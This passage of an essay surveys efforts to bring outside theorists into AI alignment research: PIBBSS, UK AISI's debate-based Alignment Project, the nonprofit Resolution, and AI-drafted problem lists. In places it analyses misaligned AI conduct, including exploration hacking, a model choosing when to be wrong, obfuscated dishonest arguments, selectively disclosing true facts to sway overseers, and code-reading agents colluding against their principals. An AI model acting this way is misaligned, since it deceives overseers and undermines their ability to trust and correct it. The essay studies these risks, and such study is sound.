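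A three-month residence is easier for a doctoral student than for a professor. The Cape Town fellowship pays $3,000 a month plus accommodation, is full-time and overlaps with the teaching year in the northern hemisphere. OpenAI gave Aaronson much more flexible terms. The average PIBBSS fellow in 2023 had about three years more research experience than the average 2022 fellow, but the typical fellow was still finishing a doctorate or working as a postdoctoral researcher. Weil and Liokumovich, both assistant professors, are the most senior fellows whose positions the organisers mentioned.

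Academic careers also conflict with the programme's goals. In 2022 the organisers thought that fellows were holding back results for journal papers when quick forum posts would have let other researchers respond sooner. They planned to take more care before accepting people with these incentives. But an assistant professor who needs papers to get tenure has those incentives, so this policy could exclude some of the outside experts the fellowship was meant to attract.

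A shorter format, the *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025), looked better suited to them. It lasted six weeks, allowed remote participation and paid $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. Its main aim was to develop a research proposal with a mentor, which is close to what the professor of complexity theory needs. In 2026 Iliad replaced this pilot with the Intensive and a three-month fellowship, both in person (*Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*). This gives people more time to produce results but makes it harder to keep another job. PrincInt also offers two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute in Toronto, but these are meant for people early in their careers.

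Nearly all the evidence about results comes from the programmes themselves. The organisers judged that between 6 and 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress. Their 2026 advertisement lists Anthropic, UK AISI, Oxford and Harvard among the places where alumni have worked, but not how many of the 73 alumni went to each or how many left the field. Some would probably have moved into AI safety anyway, since they had applied to a programme about it.

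The roughly 20 people PIBBSS interviewed but did not accept in 2022 would make a natural comparison group for its fellows, but nobody seems to have published what they did next. A participant in the discussion of *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggested a multi-year study of people from several training programmes, including PIBBSS. PIBBSS publishes summaries but shares the full version of its 2024 review only with funders.

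## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving works, is a research body inside the British government. In 2025 it tried to write questions for whole disciplines, rather than for one newcomer at a time as a fellowship does, and then pay people to answer them.

The institute's alignment team explained its method in May 2025. It thought that researchers who can't see which problems are most critical drift towards whatever is "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable" and neglect the rest. So the team began with what a developer would have to show before anyone should trust an AI system. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power call this a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The method has five steps:

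1. Choose a proposal for aligning AI, such as training a model by debate.
2. Sketch the safety case a developer would make if the proposal worked, as one main claim and the smaller claims that support it.
3. Mark the claims that nobody can yet defend.
4. Restate each gap as a problem in an established field, and say what the solver may take for granted.
5. Find experts in that field who don't work on alignment, and fund them.

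UK AISI tried this on debate first. It chose honesty as the property to guarantee, partly because a dishonest system could hide what its overseers most need to know and because honesty is easier to define than most other things people want from AI. To show that debate had produced a trustworthy system, a developer would have to defend four claims, and each has a gap.

| What the developer must show | Why nobody can show it yet | Field that might help |
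|---|---|---|
| Training taught the models to play the debate game well | A model might avoid its best moves on purpose, so that training never reinforces them ("exploration hacking") | Learning theory |
| The game rewards correct answers if the models play it well | A liar can build an argument whose flaw nobody can find, and human judges make systematic errors | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
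| The model behaves the same way after release | It will meet situations unlike those in training | Learning theory |
| Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety | The model might choose when to be wrong | Learning theory |

The gap in the last claim is the least obvious. The team hopes for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training method will produce the intended behaviour given enough data, time and computing power. Such proofs usually allow a small error rate. If a model is wrong on at most one question in a million and people ask it ten million questions a day, it can give up to ten wrong answers a day. If the errors are random, most will do little harm, but a model that could choose when to be wrong might give all ten wrong answers to questions about power grid security.

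Dividing the argument this way lets people work on its gaps separately. One gap is "eliciting bad contexts", or finding the inputs on which a model would misbehave. A theorist improving debate can assume that somebody else will close this gap. An interpretability researcher can try to close it without decoding the whole network or learning much about debate.

The team concluded that alignment already had enough problems for ten times as many theorists, though it gave no count of either. It also concluded that people could understand most of these problems without fully understanding the debate safety case. But when it introduced its own list of open problems, it said that many were "not concrete enough to work on yet". Aaronson was still looking for suitable problems that October.

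One reader of the agenda doubted that debate would work but liked the subproblems because many would be useful under other approaches. The reader sorted them into theorems about particular debate games and attempts to formalise fuzzy notions, and warned that some notions, such as systematic human error, are too big to formalise this way. If a model of human judgement is detailed enough, every error looks systematic, and defining the term becomes as hard as alignment itself. A team member replied that the institute could start from ε, the share of questions that people get wrong, without a full model of their errors. The team member added that sketching the safety case had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before. Writing such a sketch can therefore change the writers' views about which problems matter, which few lists of problems do.

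### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Complexity theorists got the most detailed problems, and most of these came from one weakness in debate. In Irving's example about counting primes, Bob could refute a false total because he could work out which half of the count was wrong. But a dishonest debater can choose an argument in which Bob cannot find the error.

Suppose Alice claims that a 200-digit number N is prime, when it is the product of two 100-digit primes. Bob knows she is lying, because fast tests can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. The judge doesn't understand those tests and trusts only long division. If N is composite, it has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice splits the possible factors up to the square root into a lower and an upper half, and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob has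 to guess which, because nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number. Alice then splits the half he picks in the same way, and he has to guess right more than 300 times in a row to reach the factor.

Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, because she only has to divide the range. UK AISI calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute, meaning roughly that each small addition to the problem doubles the work.

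If N were prime, an honest Alice could give the same argument, and Bob would find no flaw because there was none. The judge therefore has no good way to respond to arguments that nobody can refute, since believing them would let liars win and dismissing them would make honest debaters lose with true claims. In this example she could learn the fast test, but there may be no such test for a thousand-step argument about whether a drug is safe.

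### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a new game, prover-estimator debate, that changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a smaller claim where his estimate is wrong, and the debate continues there.

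In a simplified version of the game about N, Alice might divide the range into 1,000 parts and claim that none contains a factor. Bob gives each part a 99.9 per cent chance of being clear. If the judge treats the parts as independent, the chance that all of them are clear is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the judge has no reason to accept Alice's claim. To win, Alice must show that one of Bob's figures is wrong, but she can't because she doesn't know where the factor is.

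Bob's figures can also put an honest prover at a disadvantage. If N is prime, Alice has to convince the judge that some part is certainly clear when Bob gives a 99.9 per cent probability that it is. On questions without a proof, she may not know the probability to within a tenth of a percentage point herself. The theorems about the game therefore assume stability, which means roughly that small errors in Bob's figures make little difference to the conclusion.

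An argument with 1,000 steps is unstable if every step has to hold, but one based on several independent pieces of evidence is much more stable. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least three of five studies are sound, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being sound. The conclusion is then 99.9 per cent likely. If Bob lowers each study's chance by one percentage point, the conclusion is still 99.8 per cent likely. To make it look doubtful, he would have to put each study's chance near 50 per cent, and Alice could easily point to an error of that size.

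The new game prevents one kind of lying but covers fewer arguments. UK AISI acknowledges that most real chains of reasoning have at least one unstable point, such as the step where somebody decides what the question means. The theorems assume that everyone knows where these points are, which the institute considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Independence is also hard to check when an AI supplies the evidence. If all five studies used the same faulty data, they would count as one study, and the conclusion would be 95 per cent likely at best.

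### One precise problem and one vague one

UK AISI lists 34 subproblems for complexity theorists. One concerns the proof that a good enough estimator exists, and that proof relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The institute suspects that the exponential running time is unavoidable and asks theorists to prove this or find a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions that would allow a fast algorithm.

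The theorem describes what happens once both players are good at the game, but a developer has to train them to that point. If only an exponential-time search is sure to find a good estimator, there is no theoretical guarantee that training will find one, and the claim that the models play well must rest on experiments. A fast algorithm would be encouraging, but it would not show that training succeeds, since developers train networks by small adjustments and would not run that algorithm.

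A complexity theorist could start on this problem after reading one paper, without any opinion about AI. Referees could check a fast algorithm directly. It would be harder to prove that no fast algorithm exists, because for most natural problems nobody can prove outright that exponential time is needed. A theorist would more likely show that a fast algorithm would break an accepted assumption, perhaps one that encryption depends on, and referees in the field are used to judging such results. The request for "natural assumptions" is less precise, since two referees might disagree about what is natural.

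The same list ends with a "moonshots" heading, under which UK AISI asks whether there are other ways to build and deploy advanced AI that credibly reduce the risk from misaligned systems, and how hard they would be to achieve. It offers three suggestions for reading but no subproblems. The question restates the whole alignment problem, and a complexity theorist is no better placed to answer it than anyone else.

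Some items lie between these two. Debate aims at correct answers, but for the many questions whose answers nobody can establish, the institute would settle for the model's honest best guess. Under its first attempt at a definition, a model's answers are honest if no small circuit, even one with access to the model's abilities, can do much better than chance at telling the correct answers from the wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of hard questions correctly. If a simple program built on the model can pick out most of the wrong answers, the model had the information to do better and didn't use it. If no such program exists, the wrong answers were probably honest mistakes. UK AISI asks whether this definition is useful and whether it would allow a more efficient form of debate. Anyone can check a theorem that uses the definition, but deciding whether the definition captures honesty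 takes philosophical judgement.

### Problems for economists and learning theorists

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* has 14 subproblems. One of the more precise begins with a theorem that the economist Gabriel Carroll published in 2015. Suppose an owner pays a contractor half of what a project earns. The owner knows of one option the contractor has, which earns 100 and costs the contractor 20, leaving him 30. The contractor may also have options the owner doesn't know about, but he will take one only if he expects it to leave him at least 30. His half of the expected earnings must then be at least 30, so the owner's half is too. Carroll proved that when the owner doesn't know all the contractor's options, no other kind of contract guarantees the owner more than one that pays the contractor a well-chosen share of the earnings.

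The proof assumes that nothing the contractor does can cause a serious loss. But a contractor who can't pay for losses might find a scheme that earns 10,000 nine times in ten and loses a million the tenth time. His half share of the earnings is worth 4,500 on average, so he takes the scheme, while the owner expects to lose 95,500. An AI system may well have options like this. UK AISI therefore asks for the best arrangement when the owner must weigh the chance of harm against the system's usefulness. An economist would readily recognise this as a research question, but she would first have to decide how to model the harm, and someone would have to explain what plays the part of payment for an AI.

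Another item, how to think about which of an AI's actions a contract can cover, is a discussion topic with no result that a referee could check. The items for economists also include the open problems that Critch and two colleagues published in 2022 about programs that can read each other's code, so MIRI's work on FairBot is now on a government's list.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* separates established subproblems from questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work. The eight items below come from four fields. The grades are rough, and a specialist might change some of them.

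| Problem | Field | Stated in the field's terms | Referee can judge | No full picture of alignment needed | Case for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does finding a good estimator require exponential time? | Complexity theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Are there other credible ways to build safe advanced AI? | Complexity theory | No | No | No | Yes |
| What arrangement is best when an agent may have harmful options? | Economics | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
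| Which of an AI's actions can a contract cover? | Economics | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| How fast can further training make a model forget its safety constraints? | Learning theory | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Why do some batch sizes work better than others in training? | Learning theory | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weak |
| How likely are language models to become deceptive? | Learning theory | No | No | No | Yes |
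| Does weighting raters by their confidence reduce error? | Cognitive science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The exponential-time question and the question about raters do best, and both came from people who had worked on debate for years. That experience probably explains much of the unevenness. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says that some fields have more detailed lists mainly because the institute's staff and collaborators had concentrated on them. An economist got fewer and vaguer problems than a complexity theorist because fewer people had already narrowed the problems in her field.

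A newcomer could do least with the most plainly relevant problems, such as the likelihood of deception. The question about forgetting is an exception. A learning theorist could define forgetting as a rise in the rate of harmful answers, choose a simple model of training and try to prove an upper limit on that rise. The institute left the definition and the model to the theorist, and the result would depend on both.

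### The funding round

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. Its notice on the government's grants website, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject and said that solving alignment would need researchers who "may have never considered this topic before".

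Those people had to decide quickly, because the deadline for a first short application was 10 September, six weeks after the launch, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. A professor who had never thought about alignment would have had to read the lists, find a problem and form a team over the summer. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute was paying.

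The Alignment Project drew a much larger response than any earlier attempt to bring outsiders into alignment. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge drew 197 proposals, and PIBBSS had 121 applicants in its first year. The comparison is a little unfair, since a grant of up to £1 million attracts teams that a prize of a few thousand dollars would not. Some applicants probably already worked on AI and wanted funding.

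The institute shortlisted 101 proposals after judging how relevant, feasible, innovative and practical they were, and whether the team could carry them out. Each applicant on the shortlist then spent four weeks working with a "research sponsor" from the institute on the project's theory of change, plan and budget. A panel that did not include the sponsors made the recommendations, and each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

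The project combined a list of problems with mentor-like help, in which the sponsor knew where a result would fit in the safety case and the applicant knew what her field could deliver. But only shortlisted applicants, one in eight, received this help. At the first stage, applicants had to work out from the lists both a well-defined problem and how it bore on alignment.

The Alignment Project awarded grants to 60 projects from eight countries, about six in ten of those shortlisted. The UK government announced them in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which put the fund at more than £27 million, or about £450,000 a project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. Successful applicants could also get computing credits and advice from an alignment expert during their work.

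### Economists and physicists

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are among the best-known economic theorists to have taken up alignment. UK AISI had cited their work twice in the research problems it posed to economists. They and their colleagues will use mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome, and information design, the study of what a decision-maker should learn and when.

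A standard example in information design comes from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, whose paper is also on UK AISI's list. A judge convicts a defendant if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so with no further evidence she acquits everyone. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose which tests to run, but must report the results truthfully. He picks a test that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though he told no lies and she reasoned correctly. An AI system that chose which true facts to show its overseers could influence their decisions in the same way, and a check on false statements, like the random check on the lying adviser, would never catch it.

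Bergemann and Morris also plan to study "memory design". A human adviser can't promise to forget what he has heard, but a developer can wipe an AI's memory or restore an earlier copy, so there may be ways to influence an AI that economists have never had reason to study. UK AISI says the aim is a more systematic framework for balancing capability and safety, which is broader than any single item on its list. Other economists will be able to check the theorems, but the quality of the framework will be a matter of opinion.

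The physicist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Standard optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. For example, two solutions might fit the training data equally well, a complicated one that does what the developers intended and a simple one that only appears to. With a known distribution, developers might calculate the chance of reaching each and change the settings to favour the intended one. They would still need another way to identify the intended solution.

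The project will test the optimiser at a meaningful scale and test whether a change to the attention blocks, a standard component of language models, makes training faster. Faster training would also help companies trying to build stronger models, so part of this project could speed up AI development as well as safety research.

### How many were newcomers

Ganguli was not new to the field. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists him among the recipients of $16.6 million for work on understanding deep learning to help with alignment. Public descriptions of ten of the 60 projects give only a rough idea of how many other grantees were newcomers.

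- Two projects come from outside machine learning altogether: the economists', and one by Yonatan Kahn, a physicist in Toronto who will use simulated particle-physics data to study how networks learn. Both are in UK AISI's or Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*'s accounts of the awards.
- Silverstein and Ganguli's project is a mixture of new and old.
- Four apply statistics or related mathematics. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang are at the University of Alberta, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one project led by Ben Van Roy and one led by John Duchi.
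- Three come from people who already worked on AI systems. They are LawZero, the nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, a group at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen that studies whether models notice they are being tested, and Zhijing Jin in Toronto, who will use game theory.

By a strict definition, two or three of these ten teams are outside experts, and if the rest of the list is similar, so are 12 to 18 of the 60. Counting the statisticians would raise the figure to about 40, but Kong and Jiang already hold research chairs in AI and Van Roy has long worked on machine learning. These estimates are based on field and affiliation, and they may be too high because UK AISI picked three of the ten to show how varied its grants were, and universities are more likely to publicise unusual awards. Even the low estimate would mean more established outsiders than MIRI's workshops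 seem to have attracted in 2013.

Jiang's project is a good example of matching an outside method to an existing problem. UK AISI's list for complexity theorists includes ARC's problem of estimating the chance of very rare failures. Statisticians have standard tools for rare events, and Jiang thinks people who evaluate language models underuse them. Her results could matter for safety even if debate never works.

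It is too early to judge the grants by their results. A project that started in March 2026 and kept to the recommended length would finish between September 2026 and March 2028. The Canadian grants last a year and may be extended for a second, and the Tübingen group has two years. The institute pays monthly against milestones and requires a final report, which its own team will review, so it will at least check whether the researchers did what they promised. Those checks might not show whether the work had narrowed any gap in the safety case.

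### Resolution

The government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI later said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. About 740 teams had applied without success, and any that had planned to try again now had no obvious place to apply.

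By July 2026, Irving and other members of the alignment team had helped found Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent. Their partners came from Timaeus, whose head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment, the group's focus. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its goal is to find principled reasons to believe, in advance, that a powerful system will be safe. Its founders don't expect the mostly experimental work at AI companies to provide such reasons.

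Resolution also has more money than the Alignment Project had. It announced a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and its computing needs. The whole process took six weeks from the first conversation, the same amount of time that applicants to the Alignment Project had to write their first form.

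Resolution's founders want to bring people together in one organisation, whereas the Alignment Project had paid 60 teams to work where they were. In May 2025 Irving's team had stressed that most problems could be tackled separately and that many people could work on them at once. Resolution's founders argue that the approaches depend on one another. For example, debate is useless if training can't reach the honest strategy, and learning theorists may know when it can do so. If separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have few chances to combine what they know.

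These positions can both be right. A complexity theorist can settle the exponential-time question alone, but she can't decide alone whether it will still be the right question once learning theorists know more about training. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Their new organisation puts the people who choose the problems in the same building as the people who solve them, and outsiders who stay in their own departments will see less of how the problems are chosen.

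For an established theorist who is ready to change jobs, Resolution may be the best offer so far. It is hiring experienced researchers at well above academic pay, and has an office in Berkeley and staff working remotely from London and Melbourne. Its planned research areas include complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and it invites proposals for others. It doesn't plan to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that this could reduce their opportunities. A professor who wants to keep her chair, as Bergemann and Morris have, can only hope for a share of its small budget for outside grants.

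Resolution's agent foundations team continues MIRI's older line of research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names five members, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who both worked on MIRI's earlier problems. The team will soon recruit more experienced researchers, and later interns and junior staff. Its current projects concern what concepts are, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

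These subjects overlap with old questions in philosophy, economics and mathematics, and Gillen wants curiosity to be part of the team's motivation. But the team is trying to create new theory, so a newcomer would join the search for the right questions, with MIRI's papers as background reading. Gillen also thinks that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and gives higher priority to slowing the race towards it.

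## Problem lists written by AI, and AI that solves well-posed problems

In the summer of 2026, some mathematicians who had never cared about AI risk began asking what they should do instead of mathematics. The mathematician who started the thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* had spent the previous year telling colleagues, who responded with incredulous stares, about a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI. In 2026 the stares continued, but colleagues also asked, "So what should I do now?", and the mathematician had no good answer.

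Most of them feared for their jobs rather than for humanity. According to the post, amateurs were getting chatbots to prove serious theorems, and senior researchers were leaving for AI companies. When a reader asked for sources, the mathematician cited almost nothing but private conversations. One commenter thought the big results were instead coming from strong professionals who knew what to ask, and another doubted that most mathematicians would lose their work. The thread is therefore good evidence of the mood in one circle but weaker evidence about the profession.

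The post aimed mainly to make sure mathematicians heard the arguments about risk before joining an AI company. Recruiting them to alignment was "a stretch goal". BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July and left the University of Toronto for OpenAI, already considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. He will also be scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to quantify the risks of AI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*).

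Less famous people may not be able to apply. A mathematician leaving a postdoc for safety work wrote in the thread that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an essay by Xiaoyu He, who thinks his fellow mathematicians cope with heavy things by turning to "enticing little puzzles". A list of entry problems could help them cope whether or not it helps with alignment.

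### What AI has proved and who has checked it

The mathematicians had reason to worry, because in May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. He had guessed that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Experts took the disproof seriously. *Math for AI safety*, a survey by the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), cites a paper in which nine mathematicians, including Tsimerman and Timothy Gowers, comment on it.

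On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, which it credited to an internal version of its Astra model. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI chose problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. The new results include limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and an example of a "non-sofic" group, a kind of algebraic object that mathematicians had long looked for without knowing whether it existed.

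OpenAI published the proofs as a 249-page manuscript and as a set of files in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Anyone who leaves a gap in a Lean proof has to mark it with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's files contain no such markers. Scientific American reports that many of the experts who went through the manuscript grew frustrated with its academic standards.

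It is hard to tell how often the model fails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts the cost at under $2,000 a problem, while Scientific American gives $2,000 as the total. Either figure is small next to a mathematician's salary, but Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. A list of problems chosen in advance gives a better idea of the failure rate. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, keeps a set of 50 open problems that have resisted professionals, and MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reported in August that AI systems had solved three. Three is still a lot for problems of this kind. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like the unit-distance disproof an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research.

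Claims came faster in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it had made progress on more open problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had reported advances too. Days after the release, OpenAI said that a different, unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Willison calls the result impressive. The problem's $1 million prize requires publication followed by at least two years of scrutiny.

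### A list that Claude and GPT drafted

Levine wrote his survey to recruit mathematicians to AI safety. He organizes the subject by mathematical fields such as logic, probability, algebra and geometry. He also states eight open problems that he thinks a working mathematician can start on without experience in AI safety. He asks readers to take what he calls a civic stance, choosing from the theorems they could prove the ones likely to do the most good.

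AI models did much of the work of finding the problems.

1. Claude Opus 4 read about 100 papers on AI safety and summarised their results and techniques.
2. Levine supplied the structure. Opus drafted the sections in his style, and he edited them heavily.
3. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems.
4. Levine asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check which problems were still open, well-posed and plausibly relevant to safety.
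5. The problems that passed became the first entries in a public repository called MAIS, for Math for AI Safety.

In his announcement, Levine described the repository as more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas and called it "very much a work in progress". For comparison, MIRI's director estimated in 2012 that defining the institute's problems would take two months of Yudkowsky's time.

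While auditing the first problem on the list, Sol also found a gap in Critch's 2019 proof of his bounded version of Löb's theorem, which lets two programs cooperate after a search of limited length. Sol proposed a repair, Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July, and a version of the theorem now has a machine-checked proof. Any logician can confirm the gap, but Sol's verdicts on relevance have no such check, because they are one model's judgments of another model's guesses about what matters for safety.

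The public response has been small so far. Mario Brčić's separate collection of machine-checked proofs on AI safety includes verdicts on solutions submitted to MAIS problems, so at least a few readers have tried them. Aaronson and others commented on a draft of the survey. The harshest criticism in the announcement thread, that such problems are ill-defined or too hard, was about MIRI's older problems.

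### Grading the problems

Problem MAIS-08 builds on a known experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, and when the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and the agent to a two-layer network, and places the coin at random in a small share of the training games. The solver must work out how likely the trained network is to go right when the coin lies to its left.

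A simpler version replaces the network with a linear rule. Suppose the corridor is 10 steps long and the coin is always at the right end during training. The agent calculates A × (distance to the coin) + B, where the distance is negative if the coin is on its left, and moves right if the total is positive. In training the distance is always positive and "right" is always correct, so a positive A alone or a positive B alone would be enough. Standard training, if it runs long enough, settles on the ratio of A to B that leaves the widest margin for error, whatever values it started from.

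- If the programmer measures distance in steps, the ratio is 1 to 1. With the coin five steps to the left, the total is proportional to −5 + 1 = −4, and the agent goes left to the coin.
- If the programmer measures distance in corridor lengths, a step counts as 0.1 and the ratio is 1 to 10. The total is then proportional to −0.5 + 10 = 9.5, and the agent walks away from the coin.

The choice of units determines which goal the agent learns, though the training data look the same either way. Nobody knows which goal a network with as few as two neurons in its hidden layer will learn, even when the coin never moves in training.

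An analyst or a probabilist could start on this problem immediately, and a referee could check a proposed formula against counts from thousands of trained tiny networks. The problem is reasonably relevant to alignment, where a central worry is a system that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. But a corridor is far simpler than a language model, and the solver gets no help in extending a result from one to the other.

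MAIS-01 comes from Critch's version of FairBot, which considers only proofs up to a length k. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough, but nobody has worked out explicitly how large. The problem is to find how many symbols the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can require, given a short proof of its hypothesis. Real programs could cooperate this way if two copies of FairBot need 10,000 symbols, but never if they need more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

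This is a well-posed question for a logician, but it has little relevance because the AI agents companies now deploy do not search for proofs about one another. Levine also points out that agents that can read each other's code could use it to collude against the people they work for, so it isn't obvious that a small number would be good.

The table grades five of the eight problems in the survey by the four tests.

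| Problem | Stated in the field's terms | Referee can judge | No full picture of alignment needed | Case for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS-01: how long a proof do two cooperating programs need? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| MAIS-04, first case: does penalising the average overlap between a network's features reduce the largest overlap? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| MAIS-06: are the simplest solutions to a small arithmetic task always ones a person can read? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
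| MAIS-07: does a measure of complexity rise each time a network learns something new? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| MAIS-08: how often does a small network learn the wrong goal? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The first case of MAIS-04 is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose three pairs of features each overlap by 0.3, so the average squared overlap is 0.09. If two pairs don't overlap at all and the third overlaps by 0.5, the average falls to 0.083 even though the largest overlap has grown. A penalty on the average could therefore lead training to increase the largest overlap. The problem gets only "partly" for the referee because it doesn't specify the penalty's strength or the number of features, and the answer may depend on both.

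MAIS-06 concerns a network that adds two numbers, a and b, on a clock with p hours. The network can do this with waves. If a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the sum, the result contains a wave in a + b, because 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). Other neurons cancel the unwanted terms, and a person can read the whole method off the weights. Singular learning theory, the subject of Liokumovich's fellowship, predicts that an ideal Bayesian learner will favour solutions with the smallest learning coefficient. The problem is whether every solution to this task with the smallest coefficient uses the wave method. For a clock with five hours and a network with nine neurons, one counterexample would settle the question, and a computer algebra program might find one.

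MAIS-07 is a different kind of problem, because the solver must "formulate the right local invariant" before proving anything about it, and two referees could disagree about which invariant is right. Claude and GPT had the same difficulty here that people who write such lists keep having.

The survey's problems do about as well as the best ones on UK AISI's list and have the same weakness in the last column. But Levine picked them as highlights, so they are weak evidence of the quality of the other hundred pages.

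### Proved by machine and still empty

Also in August 2026, a long-standing participant in the alignment forums collected eleven open problems in alignment, from value learning to safe deployment, and tried to reduce each to a proposition that is either true or false. Claude Fable helped write the propositions in Lean and prove what could be proved.

The exercise was somewhat useful because it forced the participant to split corrigibility in two. A system can accept correction while somebody tampers with the channel people use to check it. But a reader who opened the Lean files found that some of the theorems had very little content.

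One theorem proved that in a debate with perfect play, the side defending the truth wins if the judge is right about the basic facts. The reader replied that a judge who is right about all the basic facts can quickly work out the answer alone. In Irving's version, the judge needs the debate because there is time to check only one number out of a thousand, a limit the theorem left out.

A second theorem was supposed to show that one mistake by the judge can certify a false claim, but its proof covered only one example in which both the judge and the verdict were wrong. A third had a long name about debate, truth and the judge's correction, but the reader thought it amounted to trivial inequalities between whole numbers, with variables named after parts of a debate.

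An invented theorem in the same style shows how this can happen. It defines a situation as a pair of whole numbers called truth_capacity and correction_channel, and states that there is a situation in which truth_capacity is greater than zero and correction_channel is not. The pair 1 and 0 proves it, and Lean will accept the proof. The proof would still work if the numbers were called apples and pears, but a reader who sees only the original names may think it shows that debate can find the truth while human correction fails.

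Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, but it can't check whether a variable called correction_channel has anything to do with correcting an AI. Readers also have to examine the axioms, because Lean accepts them without proof. A file can therefore assume the claim that is hardest to prove without containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Several of the participant's propositions were axioms, and one asserted that in every system the integrity of the correction process is linked to that process's survival. The participant had meant these axioms as hypotheses for others to examine.

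Ordinary mathematics has a milder form of this problem. Levine imagines a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean is an easy example, because the result never goes below zero. There, 3 − 5 is 0, and Lean can prove that n − 5 is at least 0 for every whole number n. A mathematician who overlooks this rule gets a certified proof of something she would call false. For the density of sphere packings, she can compare the Lean statement with the textbook one, which experts settled long ago, but there is no textbook statement of "the model does not deceive its overseers" to compare with.

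The participant accepted most of the criticism, agreed that the third theorem's name was misleading, and invited the reader to join the project. The reader thought that genuine reductions of alignment problems to propositions could be important, but doubted that this method was producing them.

### Choosing problems instead of solving them

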